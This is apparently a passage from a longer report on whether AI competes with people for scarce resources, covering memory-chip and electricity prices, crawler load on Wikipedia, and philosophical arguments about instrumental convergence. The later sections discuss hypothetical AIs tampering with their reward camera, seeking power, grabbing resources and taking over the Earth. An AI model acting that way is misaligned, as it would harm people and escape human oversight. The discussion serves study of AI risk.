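Phones and AI servers both need DRAM, the memory that holds what a device is currently processing, and NAND flash, which stores files. In February 2026, the market research firm IDC (2026) said AI infrastructure and consumer devices were competing for the same factory capacity. By December, multiyear contracts and AI orders had tied up about half of what memory makers could produce, according to Mediasat's *IDC: Average smartphone price to hit $682 in 2027* (2026), which covers IDC's 2 December outlook.

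IDC expects the average phone to cost $586 in 2026, 28.7% more than in 2025, and $682 in 2027. It expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012. It also expects shipments of personal computers to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005.

Cheap phones account for the entire decline. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reported in August that memory costs had risen nearly 300% in a year and made up over 65% of the cost of parts in low-end phones. The maker of a $1,000 phone can absorb some of that increase, but the maker of a $100 phone can't. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That drop of 353 million is larger than the whole market's expected decline of about 317 million, so shipments of more expensive phones would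 grow slightly. Some of those will be models that used to cost $190 and now cost $210. The regional forecasts follow the same pattern. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) gives a 2027 drop in shipments of 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and 3% in the United States.

The average price exaggerates the increase for any particular phone, because the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no prices change. But IDC also assumes every major brand will charge 10 to 30% more. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half of IDC's figure.

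AI demand is only part of the cause. ICT Business' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* reports that memory makers diverted capacity to more profitable AI products, and that they had invested too little for years after a post-pandemic slump in their market. They had hardly any spare capacity when AI orders arrived. This is close to the case in the first row of the table, where supply can't grow, so the price has to rise until demand falls to match it.

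Estimates of how long this will last vary. IDC sees no relief before the second half of 2028 and thinks that even the new factories will serve AI and servers first. Some cloud companies have already secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic and thinks the prices of some types of memory could begin to fall during 2027, as Al Bayan's *أسعار الهواتف في 2027.. لماذا تدفع أكثر وتحصل على أقل؟* reports. None of these forecasts deserves much confidence, because in February 2026 IDC still expected the phone market to grow by 1.9% in 2027, and it now expects a fall of 12.6%.

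### Wholesale electricity prices

Electricity is harder to assess, because American households mostly don't pay the market price. Their bills combine the cost of power with the cost of lines, substations and other expenses, and regulators decide how utilities divide these costs among customers. The effect of new demand is easier to see in the wholesale market, where utilities buy power from generators.

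The operator of such a market runs the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), gives the average running cost in 2025 as about $31 per megawatt-hour for coal plants, $47 for gas plants and $356 for oil plants. (A megawatt-hour is about what an American household uses in a month.) Extra demand therefore has little effect on the price on a mild night, but on a hot evening it can bring in a plant that costs several times as much to run as the one before it.

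Kay and his co-authors rebuilt this process hour by hour, then reran it without the data centres' estimated consumption. In their October 2026 revision, they estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15.0% in northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money that generators received was a transfer to plants that would have run anyway, as in the example of the buyers who pay more for almost the same quantity.

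The forecast depends heavily on how the model works and on what gets built. The draft from March 2026 estimated the effect at 2 to 6% so far and 20 to 50% in 2028. That draft held the amount of power traded between regions fixed, and the revision lets it change. The revision's most useful finding is that data centres had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices in Texas, which had more data centres than any region except the one that includes northern Virginia. Kay and colleagues think the increase was probably this small because Texas led the country in building new supply.

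Local effects can be larger. A Cornell University team led by Fengqi You studied four major American grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres, and published its results in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, the team estimated that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, but made no significant difference in New York. The Dallas figure seems to contradict the figure for Texas. This may be partly because overloaded lines can raise the price in one city while barely changing the average for the whole grid, but the two teams also used different methods.

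Prices have risen most in the market for future generating capacity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. Plants take years to build, so supply barely responds, and a forecast of new demand is enough to raise the price. Prices in these auctions rose by roughly 1,000% in two years, to a record $333.44 per megawatt-day in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*.

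Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for PJM's markets, estimates what PJM's capacity auctions would have cost without data centres. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) reports that the watchdog attributed $23.1 billion to data centres, or 49% of the cost of three auctions. A fourth auction brought the total to $29.4 billion. That cost is spread over several years and all kinds of customers, and PJM estimated that higher capacity costs could add 1.5% to 5% to some household bills.

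### Why household rates can fall when wholesale prices rise

A utility has large fixed costs, and each additional customer helps to pay them. If a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours that cost $40 each to generate, it has to charge $140 per megawatt-hour. Suppose a data centre then raises sales by 10% and pushes the wholesale price up by 5%, to $42. The total cost rises to $146.2 million, but it is spread over 1.1 million megawatt-hours, so everyone's rate falls by 5%, to about $133.

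The result reverses if the data centre needs expensive new equipment. If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year on plants and lines, the rate becomes $151. If it spends that money and the data centre never opens, the other customers pay $160.

Watten and his co-authors looked for this effect in American data from 2015 to 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore wanted something that attracts data centres to a state without otherwise affecting its electricity prices, and they chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables usually run along these highways, and data centres locate near the cables. They treated the length of planned highway in each state as a natural experiment, after adjusting for population and economic output.

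Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. They find that 10% more data centre capacity lowered average household rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 left the average household's rates 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their separate estimate for those years alone is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%. When they simply compared changes within each state, the effect was close to zero. Most of the measured benefit therefore depends on the highway method, which would give a wrong answer if highways also attracted factories or anything else that affects power prices. The evidence that data centres did not raise average rates in this period is stronger than the evidence that they lowered them.

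This is compatible with the higher wholesale prices that the Dallas Fed's economists found. Their model removes the data centres but keeps the power plants, so it doesn't account for companies building some plants because they expected the demand. Watten and colleagues account for those plants and for the sharing of fixed costs, but their data end in 2024, before the expensive PJM auctions began to affect costs in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reports from federal data that household electricity prices in Virginia rose by more than 13% in the year to July 2026, though that figure includes every cause, not just data centres.

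Another study found that data centres explain only a small part of recent increases in electricity prices. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine compared 42 utilities that served 385 data centres. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, they estimate that new data centres between 2020 and 2025 added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4% of the total increase, and $5.40 to industrial prices, about 15% of the increase. The effect came from data centres that rent space to other businesses, and the researchers found no effect from the largest technology companies' own data centres.

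A June 2026 literature review from Columbia University, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes the increases to a mix of regional pressures, not to demand alone. These include grid strengthening and expansion, disaster recovery, fuel prices and government mandates. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that runs many data centres, supported the review, which is a reason to check its conclusion against other work. The independent evidence mostly agrees. Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) gives the short answer "Mostly Not. Yet." California had the largest percentage increase in household prices of any state between 2015 and 2024 but little data centre growth, and much of its recent increase paid for wildfire costs.

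The favourable result may not last, because several conditions behind it have weakened. Watten and colleagues mention a backlog of orders for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers, and federal action that has stalled wind and solar projects. They also expected data centres to have little effect on the price of natural gas, since American gas was part of a much larger world market. But the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 filled the export terminals to capacity, which cut the American market off from the world market again.

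Even so, the predicted effects on the whole economy are small. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centres to add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* estimates that losses outside the data centre industry would be less than 0.1% of national income, even if nobody builds new power plants. Two-thirds of those losses would fall on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20 to 40%. If a conflict of interests means a noticeable loss of something people need, electricity is a minor conflict in most of the United States and a more serious one in a few places.

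### Who pays for the grid

Customers also pay for new power lines, and what they pay depends as much on the rules for dividing the bill as on its size. In the Cornell study, data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, according to Kantra in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion.

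Utilities often divide such costs according to past consumption. A planned data centre has none, so existing customers pay for the lines that will serve it. Customers in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio also help pay for upgrades in Virginia, because cost-sharing rules cross state borders. The burden is heaviest for people with little money to spare. Among rural households, the proportion whose energy costs exceed 6% of income grew 76% more than it did among urban ones.

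But data centres can't explain all of the households' overpayment. Data centres underpaid by about $5.1 billion, while households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused. Even if households had covered the data centres' entire shortfall, that would account for about two-fifths of their overpayment. The old formulas evidently made households pay for other customers too.

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues on similar grounds that market rules are the real problem. It reasons that demand itself can't be what raises household bills, because similar growth in demand has different effects in different regions. A forecast of demand can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre if utilities pay generators for future availability, but not if they pay only for delivered electricity.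 This explains well why the effects differ between regions, but it doesn't show that demand is harmless, because prices in PJM were much lower under the same rules before the data centres came.

Governments have started to change the rules on who pays to power data centres. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from very large new customers, so that other customers don't pay for equipment that a data centre ends up not using. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the new generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need. In July the White House extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers, and a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make state regulators consider ways to charge data centres for their own costs.

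Charging data centres for their own power lines would remove one of the two burdens on households, but it would not lower the wholesale price, which depends on how much power everyone buys and how many plants there are. To lower that price, the companies would have to add as much supply as they use, or use less when supply is tight. Using less may be cheap. The Cornell team found that data centres could reduce the need for costly upgrades by cutting their consumption during just 22 hours of peak demand a year.

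### Crawlers and public websites

Gathering information can also leave less server capacity for other people. Reading a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up, but the servers that deliver it can answer only so many requests at once. AI companies collect text and images with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to automated programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. Bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because crawlers go through everything, including obscure pages that the foundation has to fetch from its central servers. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages at the same time, and Wikimedia can deliver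 those cheaply from copies in nearby data centres.

Wikipedia is free, so price doesn't limit this demand. A company that trains a model on the site gets the benefit, while donors pay for the servers it uses. The foundation can slow or block crawlers, and it offers companies a paid service for bulk use. Crawling doesn't make the information itself scarce, and a company could get the same information by downloading one complete copy at a quiet hour, which would inconvenience almost nobody. The harm here therefore comes from careless collection rather than from learning itself.

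### Whose demand it is

Companies and their customers, not AI systems trying to improve themselves, create all the demand described so far. Companies build data centres because people pay for AI services or because investors expect that they will, and the same buildings also handle online shopping, video streaming and ordinary office software. Making better models accounts for a modest part of the demand. By the rough estimate in the previous section, all the experiments and training behind a model like Grok 4 would use about 5 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with the 176 billion that Tom's Guide gives for all American data centres in 2023.

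The measurements therefore show that AI and people depend on the same inputs, and how fast supply responds, but they are not evidence of what an AI would want. They still bear on the harmlessness claim, because prices depend on how much someone buys, not why. An AI that improved itself by buying memory chips on the scale that the industry does now would price people out of cheap phones, as the industry has, but buying the same share of a market where supply grows easily would raise prices too little for most people to notice.

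### Whether AI agents could outbid people

People still decide what AI systems buy. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek considers what could happen if they didn't. Korinek models both people and AI agents as absorbing scarce resources and supplying services to the economy. People absorb food and housing, while agents absorb resources such as chips and electricity. Korinek describes ways agents could come to control resources of their own, both inside and outside the human system of property rights.

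Korinek argues that an economy could function without human customers, and so rejects the common reassurance that the need for customers will keep machines from displacing people entirely. In the extreme case of an economy made up only of AI agents, the agents would produce large quantities of goods and use them to build and run more agents.

People could end up with less energy even if their income doesn't fall and every transaction is lawful. Suppose that power plants can supply at most 100 units of energy a year. People earn $1,000 in total and spend a fifth of it on energy, so they pay $2 a unit and get all 100 units. Then AI agents appear that earn $2,000 in total and spend half of it on energy. Buyers now offer $1,200 for the same 100 units, so the price rises to $12 a unit and the people's $200 buys fewer than 17.

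There are three ways to prevent this or make up for it. The first is to increase supply. If it rose sixfold, to 600 units, the price would stay at $2 and people would keep their 100 units. Texas has done something like this on a small scale. This works for anything people can produce more of, which excludes land in a particular place.

Ownership can help because high prices are income for whoever owns the supply. If people owned the power plants in the example, the agents' $1,000 would go to them. But this doesn't help people who own no part of the supply. Mediasat reports that IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. Their shareholders will benefit, but most of the people who can no longer afford a phone own no shares in a memory company.

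Governments can use taxes to help those people. If a government took $1,000 from the agents and gave it to the people, the people would have $2,000 and would spend $400 of it on energy. The price would settle at $9, so they would get about 44 units. That is still less than half the energy they had before, but they would have twice as much money for everything else. Whether they were better off would depend on how well other things could replace the lost energy. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that governments could pay for such compensation by taxing the windfall of those who own scarce inputs like land. Such a tax does little economic damage because it doesn't reduce the supply of land.

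All three replies are economically sound, and together they show that competition for inputs doesn't have to make people poorer. But ownership and taxation also depend on institutions that agents with large resources would have to accept. Such an agent would have a reason to oppose the tax if it could always use more energy, but not if it already had enough.

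## Would an AI's demand for resources level off before people went without?

An agent has enough of a resource when another unit is worth less to it than what it would give up to get that unit. People reach this point quickly with most things. Hardly anyone would buy a fourth refrigerator, for example. But some writers on AI risk argue that an AI might never reach it, even with a modest final goal, because more computing power and energy can always make success slightly more certain. That is true of an agent that gives up nothing it values to get resources. If the agent has to give up even a little, its demand can level off early, so when it stops wanting more depends heavily on which losses it counts.

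### How a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand

Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, then run more tests in case the earlier ones were mistaken. Each batch of tests would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its expected payoff would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected payoff. Since the paperclips are already made, it would be acquiring all of these resources to gather information.

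In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans recounts that Bostrom later used a goal of a million paperclips. Gans explains that an agent unsure of its count has a reason to make extra paperclips. If the goal is exactly a million, it has a reason to keep improving its counting, which could use up any amount of computing hardware. An agent might stop if it completely trusted a person to say when the job was done, but Gans doubts that a far more powerful agent would trust a person that much.

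The same reasoning applies to an agent that hasn't finished its task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) discusses Minsky's theorem prover, the program that takes over the Earth to build computers. In response to people who think a smart enough AI would know what they wanted, Turner agrees that it might know. But it is searching for the plan with the highest probability of a proof, and leaving resources for people would lower that probability.

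*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies agents that learn what to do from rewards. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, explains the argument with an example. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going, and an agent sees it through a camera. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, one that the reward is the number on the box and the other that it is the number the camera sees. A rational agent would test them, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would find that the reward follows the camera, and would then try to make sure the camera always sees a 1. More energy can always reduce the danger to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people,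 so the agent would compete with people for every usable joule on Earth.

The reward in this example can't go above 1, but the agent's demand for energy is unlimited because it wants to protect the camera forever and has nothing else to spend energy on. Limiting how much an agent can gain therefore doesn't limit what it will use. Cohen and colleagues discuss one possible remedy, myopia, which means caring only about the near future. An agent that counted only the next hour's reward would gain nothing from a fortress that takes a year to build. The example is better evidence about self-protection than about learning, because the experiment with the paper takes almost no energy and the fortress takes nearly all of it.

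### When another check stops being worthwhile

Bostrom says that the paperclip agent's demand for resources could be unlimited if acquiring them had no relevant downside for the agent. A simple calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose a goal is worth 1,000,000 to an agent, there is a 1% chance that the agent has made an error, and each check removes 90% of the remaining chance of error. Before any checks, the possible error lowers the goal's expected value by 10,000, and the first check restores 9,000 of that.

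| Check | Chance of error beforehand | Gain from the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 90 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.9 |

If each check costs 1, the agent stops after four, because a fifth would cost more than it gains. If checks are free, it never stops, because every gain is above zero. In general:

gain from check n = V × p × r × (1 − r)^(n−1)

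V is the value of the goal, p is the initial chance of error, and r is the share of the remaining error that each check removes.

Higher stakes make little difference to the number of checks. If the goal were worth a billion, the agent would make seven checks instead of four. If each check used one ten-thousandth of the resources, the agent would make only four more. How quickly the returns diminish matters much more. If each check removed only 10% of the remaining error and used 1 unit of resources, the agent would make 66 checks.

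Demand can be very sensitive to cost even when returns diminish. Suppose an agent's expected loss from error is 10,000 divided by the number of units of computing power it uses. It would stop at 100 units if each cost 1, and at 10,000 units if each cost 0.0001. Such an agent could be harmless while resources are expensive and use enormous amounts once they become cheap.

The calculation also assumes that each check can catch what the others missed. If they all rely on the same faulty camera, repeating them doesn't help. The agent would stop repeating them, but it might get a better camera or use a different method, so doubts about its own instruments could lead it to seek information that takes more resources to obtain.

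This calculation includes only the costs that the agent counts, which matters more for people. Suppose the agent pays 1 for the electricity that a check uses, and other people lose 50 because they can't use it. An agent that counted both would stop after three checks, because the third gains 90 and the fourth only 9. An agent that counts only its own cost also makes the fourth check, so its demand still levels off, but one check too late. An agent that takes electricity without paying, and doesn't care about other people's losses, would never stop. A market price makes an agent bear some of the cost of what it uses, but only if it has to buy it.

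Designers can also set up an agent's environment so that thinking uses up a resource the agent needs. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents based on language models use energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, and larger models use more per token. Agents earn energy by solving jobs and earn nothing for failed attempts, so they have a reason not to use more energy on a job than it would earn them. But an agent that runs out of energy stops operating, so it also has a reason to build up a reserve. Making computation use up a needed resource may therefore lead an AI to think less but try to accumulate more of that resource.

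Turner's thesis develops a method that comes closer to counting what others lose. It rewards an agent for doing its task and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. An agent that seized a power station to double-check its paperclips would become much better able to do many other things, so its penalty would be large. The other goals can be random. Turner hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many random goals roughly constant will also leave intact whatever people care about. The method worked in small grid worlds and in a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Turner doesn't present it as a reliable way to prevent AI from seeking power.

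### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed

Minsky's thought experiment can now be compared with a real case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)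 that it also passed computer checks.

So the problem that Minsky imagined would consume the Earth took nowhere near the Earth's resources to solve. Before November 2026, nobody could rule out that a proof would take vastly more computation than anyone had. The result is evidence that even a very hard intellectual task can take far fewer resources than people would notice losing.

Checking also levelled off in this case. With a proof in Lean, a few independent checks remove nearly all the doubt with little effort. Mathematicians checked the proof more than once, but they had no reason to build a larger computer to be more certain. Many goals have no equivalent test. For example, no program can certify that a new drug will have no harmful effects in thirty years, or that a camera will always be safe.

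The proof shows that the task can be done with few resources, but it is weaker evidence that an AI choosing its own budget would use so few. Minsky's program has the proof as its only goal and decides what resources to use. Claude worked with a mathematician who guided the approach, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. A program that maximised its chance of success might have acquired far more hardware at the start, because it wouldn't have known how much the proof would need. It might also have continued after finding the proof, like the agent with 32 paperclips.

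Even when every task ends, total demand may not, because the chips that worked on one problem are then free for the next.

### Whether an AI would want resources that badly

The checking example shows that demand can level off, but not where it would for a real AI. Several philosophers argue that the case for instrumental convergence doesn't show where either. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Like the costs in the example, these values make him stop before he has all the money he could use.

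Thorstad argues that an AI would take resources at humanity's expense only if its values were very far from what people want. It might give human losses far too little weight, or value something else so highly that the achievable gains would outweigh those losses. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in that it has an undesirable goal, but it has no reason to ruin anyone.

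Thorstad tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that a language model can understand costs its instructions don't mention. It is weaker evidence of how an AI would act because, as Turner points out, an AI can know what people want without wanting it too.

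Thorstad also criticises mathematical arguments that AI would seek power, including a theorem by Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The rooms give it more possible futures than shutdown does. The theorem implies that, of all the ways to shuffle the agent's rewards among the possible situations, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutdown. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of situations that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there.

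If a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, as a defender could argue, then the number of possible situations doesn't predict what the agent will prefer, and the original argument relied on that number. Turner's thesis extends the results to a wide range of ways of making decisions, and finds that a larger proportion of them lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. That makes the results harder to dismiss, but they concern how many possible agents would seek power, not how much those agents would sacrifice for it.

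Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about costs. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have answered that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so no one can know that a superintelligence's costs will be low without knowing something about its desires. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself or collect resources would only delay the delivery.

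The milk example is convincing because the task is short. An AI with a year-long project might save time overall by spending the first month on self-improvement. Gallow's argument is therefore a reason to expect agents with urgent, simple tasks to seek few resources, but it is less reassuring about agents with long tasks.

Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are random, meaning that how much it likes one possible outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes another. An action with one certain outcome is as good as that outcome. An action with four equally likely outcomes is as good as their average, which varies only half as much as the value of a single outcome. Very high and very low values are therefore more common among predictable actions. When there are at least three options, this makes the agent somewhat more likely to choose a predictable one. Gallow notes that cognitive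 enhancement seems to make the future less predictable for an agent, because it can't know what it will choose once it is smarter. If so, an agent with random desires would be slightly biased against self-improvement.

But random desires are a poor model of a trained AI. If how much an agent liked solving 1,001 problems had nothing to do with how much it liked solving 1,000, it would often have no use for more computing power. Companies train AI to do better at tasks, and an agent that wants to do better can usually use more of it. Gallow accepts that training could make certain desires more likely, but he sets this aside because he is testing whether we should expect danger when we know nothing about an AI's goals. His result is a good objection to the argument that we should, but it doesn't predict what trained AI systems will want.

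*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original idea. Tarsney treats power as the range of results that an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. Free information never narrows this range, because an agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power could widen the range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. If they do, any agent that cares which outcome happens would accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get more of them. This matches the checking example, where the agent always wants another check if it can get one by giving up little enough.

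Most real choices increase some kinds of power and reduce others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it give one outcome of its choice a 25% chance and splits the remaining 75% equally among the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one terrible outcome should take the first option, while an agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of power can predict what agents will choose if nothing is known about their goals.

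The prediction becomes stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal. The agent might sacrifice a lot to get it, unless its prospects were already very good. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky. This offers some reassurance about AI systems that remain about as powerful as the people and institutions around them, but little about an AI strong enough to take whatever would serve its goals, the kind people would find hardest to stop.

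### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

Gans uses an economic model in which stronger parties can take whatever weaker ones own, and an AI is stronger than any person. The AI takes all available resources if it would still benefit from slightly more once it had them all. If its demand levels off before it has taken everything, people keep some.

Research can raise the level at which an AI's demand for resources stops growing. An AI that makes paperclips from metal has no use for wood until it discovers how to turn wood into paperclips. So while better methods can reduce the resources each paperclip needs, they can also give the AI a use for resources it would otherwise have left to people.

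Gans then argues that such an AI might choose not to become powerful. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems that specialise in what it needs. A system that specialised in accumulating power would have a different goal from the paperclip maker, and it would soon be strong enough to take the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would then face the same problem as people who build a superintelligence they can't control, so it would end up with more paperclips if it never switched the specialist on.

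The paperclip maker would still switch on systems that specialise in research, because they can't take its resources. On this argument, an AI has a reason to avoid one dangerous kind of improvement, but no reason to limit its research or the computing power that research needs. Gans expects the AI to get resources through voluntary trade, and concludes that people can't become worse off. That is too optimistic, because the AI's purchases could raise prices for people who had no part in the trade.

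The argument also depends on the AI having to create something with a different goal. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if one AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. The argument would also be weaker for an AI that could reliably copy itself, since a copy with the same goal would have less reason to take the original's resources. The argument is strongest if new AI systems come from training that nobody can fully predict, because an AI would then have the same reason as people to worry about its successor's goals.

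### Whether space has enough for everyone

Even if an AI's demand never levelled off, it might not need anything that people use. Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

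The Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. With r as the Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun:

share = πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6 / (2 × 1.5 × 10^11))² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

A superintelligence could in principle surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by less than a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

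This is a good answer to the argument from size alone. Whether an agent takes more depends on whether the next unit is worth more to it than what it must give up to get it, not on how much it already has, and even a billionth of the Sun's energy is a great deal of energy.

Access to space could even increase an agent's demand by making resources easier to obtain. Bostrom argues that an AI able to build self-replicating probes could gradually colonise much of the observable universe after one successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about one planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it and to calculate how best to run it. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion, because the AI would give less weight to the future effort of expanding as well as to the future benefits.

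The resources in space are also not entirely separate from the ones people need. The essay *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, so an AI that went into space for resources would find most of the nearby supply in the star that people depend on.

Until an AI can build factories in space, it would have to use power plants and chip factories on Earth, which people use too. Bostrom thinks that agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find expansion not worth the investment. That could keep an AI's demand low at this stage. If it doesn't, resources elsewhere in the solar system couldn't yet reduce its competition with people.

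Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at making and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this result depends on both countries keeping their land and workers, so it doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

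All this matters only if some superintelligence wants that much energy. Yudkowsky expects that one would, partly for commercial reasons. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. The chess program Stockfish defends its pawns because it is good at finding ways to win, even though it has no feelings about them. On this view, one AI's demand leveling off isn't enough, because companies will keep building others until one does more.

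His other reason is that an AI could end up with many goals, and even one without a natural limit would give it a use for more energy. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes a hypothetical AI that cares about from a hundred to ten million strange things. If an AI had 100 goals and each independently had a 1% chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be 63%.

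The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If each of the 100 goals had a 1% chance of giving some weight to people's survival, there would also be a 63% chance that at least one did. Very little weight might be enough to protect people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

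Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He therefore asks why the size of the solar system should matter. One answer is that it affects how much an AI would have to care. An AI confined to the Earth would have to give up everything else it wanted to do there to leave the planet to people, while one that could use the rest of the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of its energy. Even very weak concern for people could then be enough. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that AI developers know how to instil that concern, while Thorstad thinks the moral understanding of language models makes complete indifference less likely.

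## When does an agent have reason to take information from people?

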